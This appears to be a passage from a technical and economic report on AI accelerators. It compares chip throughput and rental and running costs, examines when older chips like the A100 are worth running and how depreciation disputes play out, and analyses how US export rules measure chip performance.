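These rates must include prompt tokens, because the H200 system had about seven requests in progress at 97 tokens per second each. It therefore generated about 700 tokens per second in total, less than the table gives for a single chip. This means prefill affects the results as well as decode. But the B200 has only 2.3 times the H100's FP8 speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so no mixture of the two explains a 36-fold gap.

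Comparing neighbouring rows of the table gives a rough idea of where it comes from:

| Change | Main difference in hardware | Gain at 45 | At 71 | At 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | 1.8 times the memory | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| H200 to B200 | New generation, with 2.3 times the FP8 speed and 1.7 times the bandwidth | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| B200 to GB300 rack | 72 linked chips instead of 8, and 1.5 times the memory | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
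| All three | | 12 | 26 | 36 |

A newer chip generation improves performance by roughly as much as the specifications suggest, and that gain doesn't grow with response speed. The performance gap widens at higher response speeds because of differences in memory capacity and fast links. This attribution is approximate, since the software and the arrangement of chips also differ from row to row.

Fast links matter because a mixture-of-experts model reads more of its weights as the batch grows. A batch large enough to use every expert has to read all 671 gigabytes in each step, which takes at least 12.5 milliseconds on sixteen H100s and 10.5 on eight B200s. At 97 tokens per second, a step can last only about 10 milliseconds, or somewhat longer if speculative decoding yields several tokens per step. Both systems therefore have to run small batches that use only some of the experts, and each weight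 they read serves very few users.

Spreading one copy of the model over 32 chips, as SemiAnalysis reports for decode on the racks, cuts the minimum reading time to 2.6 milliseconds on Blackwell chips. Four separate groups of eight would read four copies. But tokens then have to travel between chips in every layer with experts. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) lists the rack's links at 900 GB/s per chip in each direction, compared with 50 to 100 GB/s for the networks between ordinary servers. On H100s, which have fast links only within groups of eight, these transfers use up much of the time that the faster reading saves.

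At 97 tokens per second, the GB300 system handled about 437 requests at once, or roughly six per chip. The H100 system handled about 17, and its throughput implies that it used nearly a hundred chips.

At still higher speeds, the racks lose their advantage over smaller Blackwell servers. In SemiAnalysis' comparison of the GB200 rack with eight-chip B200 servers, the rack had 2.4 times the throughput per chip at 76 tokens per second per user and 3.6 times at 120, but only 1.09 times at 164. At that speed, the batches are small enough for eight chips to handle, and the limit is the delay in each step rather than link capacity. In a test that replayed coding agents' work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis found the GB300 rack 2.4 times ahead of the B200 at 96 tokens per second but 13% behind it at 159.

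The gap between the H100 and newer chips is also narrower on smaller models. On gpt-oss 120B, SemiAnalysis measured about 8 times the H100's throughput per chip on the GB200 at 113 tokens per second and 9 times at 159. On Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion weights and fits on eight H100s in FP8, SemiAnalysis found that the GB300's advantage in agent work fell from 12.8 times at 108 tokens per second to 9.8 times at 188. At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis reports that Hopper chips struggle to serve Kimi K3 at all.

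Software can move these ratios in either direction. On one model, MiniMax M3, eight-chip Blackwell servers beat the racks because the program that assigned requests to chips became the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues report that B200 throughput doubled at some response speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while single-server H200 results with Nvidia's own software didn't change because that software was already near its peak. A comparison made soon after a chip's launch is therefore likely to underrate it. They also found that the B300 was up to 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in FP8, where the two have the same rated speed, but only 1.1 times as fast in FP4, where its rated speed is 1.5 times as high.

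### Nvidia's claim of 30 times faster inference

Nvidia advertises 30 times faster inference for the GB200 rack. Its test used prompts of 32,768 tokens, allowed 50 milliseconds per output token (20 tokens per second per user) and compared the rack with H100 servers joined by an ordinary data-centre network. IFP, which describes the claim as a comparison with the H200, argued in December 2025 that it combined the best case for Blackwell with the worst case for Hopper. IFP divided the 30 by three factors:

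| Factor | Size | IFP's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 2 | The GB200 ran in FP4 and the Hopper chip in FP8, but companies were not yet using Blackwell's FP4 speed at scale |
| Network | 3.5 to 6 | The test model, a very large mixture-of-experts model, needed fast links among many chips, and most workloads don't |
| Price | 2.5 | Hopper chips are cheaper, so a buyer can get more of them |

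A network factor of 3.5 leaves the GB200 with 1.7 times the H200's performance for the same money. The factor of 6 leaves the two chips equal, and applies to slow responses of about 4 tokens per second, where Nvidia's own figure for the advantage fell from 30 times to 5. For large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds, industry experts told IFP to expect a Blackwell advantage of 2.5 to 5 times.

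The figure of 1.7 is too low for the systems that buyers can get. It assumes H200s connected by fast links in groups much larger than eight, a configuration Nvidia once marketed but, as IFP notes, no longer appears to sell. The price factor of 2.5 also looks too large. IFP lists cloud rents of $35.40 an hour for an eight-chip B200 server and $22.58 for an H200 server, a ratio of 1.6. Using that ratio raises the result from 1.7 to 2.7.

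Measurements from 2026 fall within the experts' range. On DeepSeek-R1 in FP8, SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 had 5.7 times the H200's throughput per chip at 65 tokens per second per user, 6.4 times at 99 and 5.0 times at 133. The GB200 costs more, so its advantage in tokens per dollar was smaller, at 3.3 to 4.2 times.

Later evidence weakens two of IFP's arguments. Its experts said that for many mixture-of-experts models, serious network penalties appear only above 300 tokens per second, but the GB200 rack already had 3.6 times the B200's throughput at 120. Patel and colleagues also wrote in February 2026 that the top AI companies were all serving models in FP4, so removing the whole factor of 2 for number format no longer makes sense. In their tests, the GB300 reached up to 65 times the H100's throughput in FP8 and up to 100 times in FP4, which suggests that FP4 increases throughput by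 about 50%. If FP4 gave the GB200 the same gain over the H200, its advantage per chip would be an estimated 8 to 10 times.

Patel and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised too little. Their conclusion is fair for comparisons with H100s serving a very large model at high speed. At 100 tokens per second, the GB200 achieved more than 30 times the H100's performance, even in FP8. At 54 tokens per second, it achieved only 11 times, and in February 2026 a mid-range provider of DeepSeek-R1 gave its users only about 35 tokens per second. The GB200 did not come near 30 times the H200's performance in any of these FP8 measurements.

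### Finding the cause of a shortfall

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decode for one request runs far above its minimum time, and more so on faster chips | Overhead from starting many kernels | Turn on CUDA Graphs and compare step times |
| The gap widens as the context grows | Attention software copies the cache or reads it several times | Compare the added time with the added cache bytes divided by bandwidth, then try other attention software |
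| Storing weights in fewer bits barely helps | Kernels poorly suited to the chip | Run the same model with kernels tuned for that chip generation |
| A smaller chip beats a larger one | Too few blocks of work to fill the larger chip | Compare the number of blocks with the number of processing units, then enlarge the batch |
| Utilisation is high but output is low | Padding, or waiting for memory | Check in a profiler how many matrix rows hold real data and why work stalls |
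| Throughput per chip drops when a model spreads over several servers | Slow links between servers | Measure the share of each step spent exchanging data |
| Throughput collapses as the target response speed rises | Batches too small to share the reading of weights | Record the number of requests in progress, and repeat with a model that fits in one server |

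## Deciding whether an older chip is worth running

A chip that can do a job may still not be worth its electricity and the space it takes up. Whether it is depends on what each token costs:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost / millions of tokens per hour

Owners, buyers and renters should put different hourly costs into this formula. An owner has already paid for the chip, so only power, cooling, space and repairs count. A buyer also has to recover the purchase price, and a renter pays the market rent.

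The table estimates running costs per chip. Server power figures come from IFP, with its H200 figure used for the H100, and the table assumes that cooling and power losses add 30%. Electricity is priced at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), roughly the US industrial price. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the data-centre company IREN is spending $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, excluding chips, on a site for Microsoft. For the cost of space, the table spreads $15 million per megawatt over 15 years. It also assumes that one chip in ten needs a $3,000 repair each year. The rents are the 21 November 2026 values of Silicon Data's chip-rent indices, as listed in its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*.

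| Per chip | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power, kW | 0.81 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Electricity and cooling, per hour | $0.08 | $0.13 | $0.19 |
| Space, per hour | $0.09 | $0.15 | $0.20 |
| Repairs, per hour | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Running cost, per hour (estimated) | $0.21 | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Market rent, per hour | $1.64 | $3.10 | $6.94 |

An A100's rent is almost eight times its running cost and well above a buyer's full cost, which includes the purchase price. Goedecke, a software engineer, puts that price at about $20,000, which adds $0.46 an hour over five years of constant use, before interest. SemiAnalysis's published costs per token imply a full cost of about $1.17 an hour for the newer H100 and $2.30 for the GB300. The H100's market rent is 2.6 times its full cost. Rents in late 2026 therefore reflect a shortage of chips as well as the cost of providing them.

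### One job of each kind on three chips

At November rental prices, an H100 costs 1.9 times as much as an A100, and a B200 costs 4.2 times as much. A newer chip is cheaper per token only if its speedup over the A100 is larger than its price ratio. The H100 has 1.6 times the A100's memory bandwidth and the B200 has 3.9 times, both below their price ratios. In BF16 arithmetic, they are 3.2 and 7.2 times as fast as the A100, well above their price ratios.

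Measured speeds give the same ranking. The memory-bound job in the next table is single-request decode on Llama-3.1-8B at 16,384 tokens of context, which *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* timed on the A100 and H100. The B200 figure is an estimate that multiplies the H100's speed by the ratio of the B200's bandwidth to the H100's. The compute-bound job is training DeepSeek-V3, using Nvidia's measurements of 368 TFLOP/s per H100 and 1,048 TFLOP/s per GB200. The A100 figure assumes 40% of its BF16 peak, and the GB200 figure uses the B200's rental price.

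| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, tokens per hour | 87,000 | 138,000 | 329,000 (estimated) |
| Decode, rent per million tokens | $18.90 | $22.50 | $21.10 |
| Decode, running cost per million tokens | $2.44 | $2.26 | $1.29 |
| Training, tokens per hour | 2.0 million (estimated) | 6.0 million | 17.0 million |
| Training, rent per million tokens | $0.81 | $0.52 | $0.41 |
| Training, running cost per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.02 |

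The decode costs are high because each chip serves a single request, without batching.

For a renter, the A100 is the cheapest chip for decode and the most expensive for training. Its lead over the B200 in decode is small, and would disappear if the B200's rent fell below about $6.20. For an owner, the B200 has the lowest running cost per token for both jobs, so an owner of all three chips who doesn't have enough work to fill them should switch off the A100s first.

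Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reached a similar result in September 2026, using published throughput and Ornn's own rental prices. It covers Llama-2-70B, a dense model, and gpt-oss 120B, a sparse model that uses only 5.1 billion weights per token. Costs are in dollars per million output tokens, and the base case allows for less than full use.

| Model and use | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
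|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, full use | 0.28 (estimated) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2-70B, base case | 0.75 (estimated) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| gpt-oss 120B, full use | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss 120B, base case | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

The A100's cost advantage on gpt-oss 120B is too large to be a fair measure of the hardware. If the H100's rent was about 1.9 times the A100's, as in November, these costs imply that the H100 generated about 16% fewer tokens per hour, despite its faster memory and arithmetic. Different serving setups, which Ornn acknowledges, probably explain most of the gap. With equally good software, the difference in bandwidth would make the A100 about 13% cheaper per token, compared with 56% in these results. Idle time can matter more than the choice of chip, since every chip costs at least twice as much per token in the base case as at full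 use.

The case for Blackwell is much stronger for large models served at high speed. In SemiAnalysis' test of coding agents on Qwen 3.5, at 108 tokens per second per user, the full cost per million tokens was $0.078 on the H100 and $0.012 on the GB300. At the November rents, with the B300's $7.59 substituted for the GB300's rent, the costs would be about $0.21 and $0.04. These figures include prompt tokens, most of which come from a cache, so they aren't comparable with the costs per output token above.

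Electricity is a small part of the full cost of either chip. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that an H100 draws 1.37 kW and a GB300 draws 2.12 kW. At 8 cents per kWh, electricity is about 9% of the H100's full cost and 7% of the GB300's. But the GB300 produced 8.3 times as many tokens per megawatt, which matters a great deal to an operator who can't get more power.

### When retiring an A100 pays

Suppose first that an A100's place in the data centre would otherwise stand empty. Retiring the chip then pays only if its running cost is higher than its rent. With cooling, an A100 uses 1.06 kWh per hour, and space and repairs cost about $0.13:

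break-even electricity price = ($1.64 − $0.13) / 1.06 = $1.43 per kWh

That is about 18 times the assumed price, so expensive electricity alone won't retire an A100 at anything like current rents.

The electricity price at which an A100 stops being worth running is much lower for an operator who can buy GB300s at SemiAnalysis' cost of $2.30 an hour. On the training job, one Blackwell chip does the work of 8.4 A100s, so an A100-hour of work costs $0.27 on a GB300, compared with $0.21 in running costs on the A100. The A100 loses this advantage when electricity costs more than about 16 cents per kWh. For memory-bound work such as decode, a GB300 replaces only 3.9 A100s, and the threshold is about 80 cents. Some operators in places with expensive electricity should therefore stop training on A100s but keep using them for decode.

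Even where power is cheap, an operator may be unable to get a larger grid connection and have to remove old chips to make room for new ones. A megawatt of A100 servers earns about $17.7 million a year if rented out all year at the November price. Replacing them is worthwhile if the new chips earn more than that after subtracting their purchase cost. Cape Fear Advisors reports that IREN spent $29 million per megawatt on GPUs for Microsoft, which comes to about $7.5 million a year over five years at 9% interest. At that cost, the new chips would have to bring in more than about $25 million per megawatt per year.

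Whether they do depends on the length of the contract. The table uses revenue figures that Cape Fear Advisors drew from companies' filings and investor presentations. The last column reduces the A100's revenue for longer contracts in line with Ornn's price estimates. All amounts are in millions of dollars per megawatt per year.

| Contract | Revenue from new chips | After paying for the chips | A100s kept in place (estimated) |
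|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about 40 | about 33 | 17 |
| 3 years | 20 to 25 | 13 to 18 | 15 |
| 5 years or more | 9.7 to 18.7 | 2 to 11 | 14 |

On short contracts, new chips earn about twice as much as the A100s they replace, but on five-year contracts the A100s earn more. An operator who retires A100s to sell short contracts is betting that prices will stay high long enough to pay for the new chips. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different chips and customers, and CoreWeave, the cloud company that is the source of the $40 million figure, doesn't say exactly how it measures a megawatt.

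### Rents since the shortage of 2023

The case for keeping an A100 depends on rents that have moved a long way in both directions.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the first shortage | about $8 | Latent Space's *$2 H100s* |
| 2024 | about $2 | Latent Space |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data, quoted in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) |
| October 2026 | $2.74 in transactions, $3.53 advertised | EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) |
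| November 2026 | $3.10 | Silicon Data |

These sources measure rents in different ways, and the two October figures show how much the method matters. But Silicon Data's own figures rose 48% between December 2025 and November 2026, while the H100 got a year older and many more Blackwell chips came into use.

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argued in December 2025 that for most customers, renting a chip is equivalent to buying a used one, so strong demand for old chips should show up in rents. It concluded that rents didn't support the industry's claims about that demand. But a few months later, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026. CoreWeave told investors that it raised prices by about 25% across its GPU types in July.

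Ornn's spot price for the A100 also rose, by 20%, between March and September 2026, while the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%. Providers listed 13% more A100s over that period, so the price increase wasn't caused by owners withdrawing them. Ornn suggests demand for open-weight models contributed to the increase, but says its data don't establish this.

Ornn also estimates that customers would pay 80% as much per hour for an A100 under a five-year contract as under a one-month contract, compared with 60% for an H100 and 54% for a B200. A five-year A100 contract signed in September 2026 would end when the design is more than 11 years old. These prices are analysts' estimates, not binding offers, and Ornn sells data on chip prices. But at least one actual deal is consistent with them. CoreWeave renewed some A100 capacity for three years at about the price it usually gets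 for a one-year contract.

By late November, the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought some startups had committed to too many servers. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Cheaper Blackwell chips would weaken the case for running an A100 in both calculations above, because they would lower the rent it can earn and the cost of replacing it.

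Falling token prices can also make old chips unprofitable to run. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices fell sharply during the year while chip rents rose. Silicon Data's average fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to 21 November, although this average can fall without any price cut if customers switch to cheaper models. At $0.65, a company that rents an A100 has to process about 700 tokens per second to cover the rent, while an owner needs to process about 90 per second to cover running costs.

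### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the expense of buying a chip over its expected useful life, which accountants call depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Depreciating it over eight years instead of four reduces the annual expense from $10,000 to $5,000, which raises reported profits even though the chip hasn't changed.

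At the start of 2025, Alphabet assumed its servers would last six years, and Meta had just raised its assumption to five and a half. Amazon, by contrast, cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing so quickly. In July 2026, Microsoft lengthened the assumed lives of its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

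Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks these lives are too long. In November 2025, he estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, describes a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro, which gave three reasons for thinking that such fears were overstated:

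- Better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.
- Demand for inference is growing, and a larger number of old chips can often replace the newest ones.
- Chinese buyers want far more chips than they can get, and will buy old ones on the black market if necessary.

Better software is a weak argument for keeping older chips, because it also speeds up new ones. A chip's value depends on its speed relative to other chips, and the throughput of some B200 systems doubled within a few months. Older chips are still suitable for inference with small models and users who can wait, but not for running large models at high speed, where one GB300 can do the work of dozens of H100s. Smuggling to China may support prices in general, but a company that files accounts in the United States can hardly plan to sell its old servers to smugglers.

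Prices in 2026 have so far been evidence against Burry's view. By November, the A100 design was six and a half years old and still rented for several times its running cost, so a six-year life was not too long for that chip. Rising H100 rents also make it hard to argue that Blackwell had already made Hopper chips worthless. But much of Burry's $176 billion estimate covers 2027 and 2028, and chips newer than the A100.

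Ornn's estimates, which it presents as evidence for long chip lives, partly support Burry on the timing of depreciation. They imply that the hourly rent for a B200 in its fourth and fifth years will be 31% of the one-month price. The chip would earn 77% of its five-year rent in the first three years. Companies that spread the chip's cost evenly over six years would record only half of the cost in those three years, so their early profits would look too high even if the chip lasted all six.

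Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, isn't persuaded that the assumed lives are unreasonable, but criticises two features of US accounting rules. Companies don't have to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, so a single figure can combine parts that wear out at different rates. And when a company changes its estimate of an asset's life, it adjusts only future expenses, not the profits it has already reported. Suppose a company assumes six years for a $40,000 chip and decides after four that it will last only five. It has recorded $26,700 of depreciation by then, so it must record the remaining $13,300 in the fifth year, twice the usual annual amount.

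Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. An A100 that rents for $1.64 is clearly worth keeping, but whether it was worth buying depends on its total earnings since 2020, including the years when rents were low.

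### The extra cost of a training cluster

A developer who can't buy the newest chips can use a larger number of older ones instead. IFP estimated in December 2025 that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same FP8 speed. It assumed servers make up 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%, based on Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters. It also assumed purchase prices are proportional to cloud rents and networking costs grow with the number of chips.

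These assumptions are enough to reproduce most of the estimate. By IFP's figures, matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. Each H200 server rents for 55% as much ($22.58 an hour against $41.24) and uses 68% as much power:

relative cost = 2.25 × (0.71 × 0.55 + 0.19 + 0.10 × 0.68) = 1.46

The rest of the 50% probably comes from the extra layers of network switches that a larger cluster needs. The same formula gives about 3 times the cost for A100s and 10 times for V100s, both using 16-bit formats. For V100s, networking alone would cost almost seven times as much as the entire B300 cluster.

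The 50% premium is sensitive to the inputs. It falls to about 23% with November 2026 rents for the B300 and the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, but rents in a shortage are a poor guide to purchase prices. In Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek-V3, the GB200 was 2.85 times as fast as the H100. Using 2.85 instead of 2.25 raises the premium to about 84%, and slightly more if GB200 racks cost less than B300 servers. If developers could use the B300's full FP4 speed, an H200 cluster would cost four to five times as much as a B300 cluster, but measured gains from FP4 training have been far smaller than that would require.

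### Failures, software and memory

Old chips also leave service because they break, because new software doesn't support them or because the models have outgrown them.

Failures don't yet seem to be a common reason to retire older chips. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and that Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Both companies have an interest in saying so, and neither statement includes a failure rate. For newer chips, Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model gives a rough idea of the rate. It used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per chip every six years. Many were software or network faults that didn't destroy a chip.

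Repairs would have to become very frequent before an A100 stopped being worth running. At the November rent, it earns about $12,500 a year more than its running cost, enough to pay for four additional $3,000 repairs. Finding parts may be harder than paying for them, since Nvidia stopped making A100s in 2024.

Software support has a clearer end date. In August 2025, eight years after the V100's launch, Nvidia dropped the chip from version 13 of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs. On the same schedule, the A100 would lose support in 2028, three years before the end of a five-year contract signed now. Models that already run on the chip would still work with older versions of CUDA, but new models often need new kernels, which someone has to write for the old chip. The tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD's 2021 chips show that this is possible, but the work is only worthwhile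 if enough of the old chips are still in use.

Memory can rule out an old chip for some models but not others. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss 120B fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100, but Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 18 A100s, which in practice means three servers. At the November rents, those three servers would cost about $39 an hour, compared with $61 for one server with eight B300s, which can hold the whole model. The A100s would be about 15% cheaper per unit of memory bandwidth. But at every layer of the model, they would have to exchange data over the slower network between servers, and the delays could easily outweigh the 15% saving.

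## What US export rules measure

The United States limits exports of AI chips based on properties that exporters can find on a specification sheet. A limit constrains a workload only if it covers the property that is the workload's bottleneck. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, has changed the measured properties in most of its revisions since 2022. The last column of the table is inferred from the roofline calculations.

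| Date | What the rule measures | Main limit | Work it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed together with chip-to-chip bandwidth | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Training and prefill across several chips |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | TPP of 4,800, or less on a small die | Training and prefill |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth of HBM sold separately, per unit of area | 2 GB/s per mm² | Decode on chips made in China |
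| April 2025 | Memory and chip-to-chip bandwidth | The H20's levels | Decode |
| January 2026 | TPP together with total memory bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | All of these |
| November 2026 | Summed TPP of the chips a data centre provides | 12,000,000 | Training and prefill |

### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The first rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, not counting traffic to its own memory. The A100 just met both conditions, at 4,992 and exactly 600 GB/s, and the H100 was well above both thresholds.

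A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s but the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

The effect of the H800's slower links depended on the workload. Suppose a server with eight H100s or H800s runs Llama-3-70B and splits every layer across its chips, so the chips must combine partial results twice per layer. In a decode step for 32 requests, each chip sends about 147 megabytes, which takes at least 0.3 milliseconds on the H100's links and 0.7 on the H800's. With 8,192 tokens of context, reading the weights and caches takes 8.4 milliseconds, so the slower links lengthen the step by about 5%.

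To process an 8,192-token prompt, each chip sends 37.6 gigabytes. The transfer takes 84 milliseconds on the H100's links and 188 on the H800's, and the arithmetic takes another 156 milliseconds on either chip. If the software doesn't overlap the transfer with the arithmetic, the prompt takes 44% longer on the H800 server. Slower links delay training as they do prefill, although a developer can reduce the traffic by dividing the model differently. These figures are calculated, but they suggest that the 2022 rule barely slowed text generation on the chips Nvidia redesigned to comply with it.

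### October 2023: TPP and performance density

A year later, the bureau dropped the link condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the same licence requirement as the chips they came from. It kept the measure of arithmetic speed and named it total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. A chip that reaches 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. The exporter has to use dense speeds and, if different formats give different results, the highest TPP.

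For the three chips that matter most here, the BF16 figures give:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

On these chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so 8-bit figures give the same TPP as 16-bit ones. Rubin's BF16 speed, however, gives a TPP of 64,000, while its FP8 and FP4 speeds give 140,000. The rules use the higher figure.

The rule's other measure takes account of the chip's size:

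performance density = TPP / die area in mm²

Die area covers only silicon made with non-planar transistors. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could sell many small chips, each below the TPP limit, for the buyer to combine.

A data-centre chip falls in the stricter tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A milder tier covers chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could ship chips in the milder tier to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object.

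| Chip | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density | Chip-to-chip, GB/s | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | 300 | Free | Free |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

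The H20 passed by narrow margins. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 that would have put it in the milder tier. It met the density limit because Nvidia built it on the H100's large die and disabled most of the arithmetic units, whose area still counts. On a die smaller than 740 mm², the same TPP would have put the H20 in the milder tier.

Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth, and the rules stopped using chip-to-chip bandwidth as a criterion in October 2023. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and restore the 900 GB/s chip-to-chip bandwidth that it had reduced on the H800.

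TPP is a good measure for training and prefill, but it can be badly wrong for decode. The pending Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s that IFP counted in 2025 had the combined TPP of about 194,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.55 million H100s. An official who looked only at TPP would have underestimated the orders' capacity for memory-bound work by a factor of eight.

### December 2024 and April 2025: memory

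The Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled memory bandwidth in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau began to require a licence for HBM sold by itself if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves about 819 GB/s and covers roughly 110 mm², or about 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre. The limit covered every kind of HBM then in production.

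Chinese companies that design their own accelerators need to buy or make HBM, so this limit affects how fast Chinese chips can decode and how large a model they can hold. But it did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM on board even though it could not freely buy that memory separately.

The government closed that gap in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia. In a securities filing of 15 April, the company said it had been told it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was the first US restriction to cover a complete chip because of how fast it moved data.

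The filing gave no numbers for these limits. The investment bank Jefferies estimated the memory bandwidth limit at 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s, less than half the H20's bandwidth. If that is right, even an A100 with reduced arithmetic performance would have exceeded the limit, and a chip designed to comply would have been slower than an A100 at all memory-bound work.

The restriction lasted only a few months in practice, although Nvidia still had to apply for licences. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The government issued the first ones in August, under an arrangement that gave it 15% of the revenue.

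### January 2026: arithmetic and memory together

The next rule set limits on both quantities in the roofline model, compute and memory bandwidth. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the family of memory chips that includes HBM. Above either limit, officials apply a presumption of denial.

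The table applies both limits to eight chips. AMD's MI325X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X but faster memory. The figures for the B30A, the Blackwell chip Nvidia proposed for China, assume that the chip is half of a B300.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Within both limits |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Within both limits |
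| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Within both limits |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Within both limits |
| B30A | about 27,000 | about 4,000 | TPP too high |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Both too high |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Both too high |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | Both too high |

The bureau names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the limits are just above the MI325X's specifications. The choice of number format matters for the B30A. Its TPP would be about 18,000 in BF16, which is within the limit, but its faster FP4 arithmetic raises its TPP above the limit.

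A chip just below both limits would reach about 1,310 TFLOP/s in BF16 and have a ridge point of about 202 FLOP per byte, close to the H200's 206. It would have 58% of a B200's BF16 speed and 81% of its bandwidth. It would have about a third of Rubin's BF16 speed and bandwidth, but only 15% of its FP8 speed. The rule therefore allows China a chip that is reasonably good at everything, whereas the 2023 rule allowed one that was excellent at decode and poor at training.

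Two further conditions make another China-only chip like the H20 unlikely. According to its summary, the rule applies only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the bureau published it in January 2026. The rule also caps exports to China at 50% of US sales of the same product. The introduction to the rule expresses this cap in shipments and the regulatory text in aggregate TPP, which are equivalent for a single chip model. A company that had sold a million H200s in the United States could send 500,000 to China. A chip never sold in the United States would have a cap of zero.

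Exporters also have to prove their figures. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips, or a sample of each batch, on US soil. It confirms their TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, and must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. Testing matters for chips whose limits come from disabled circuits or reduced clock speeds, because a buyer can't easily see those on a finished chip.

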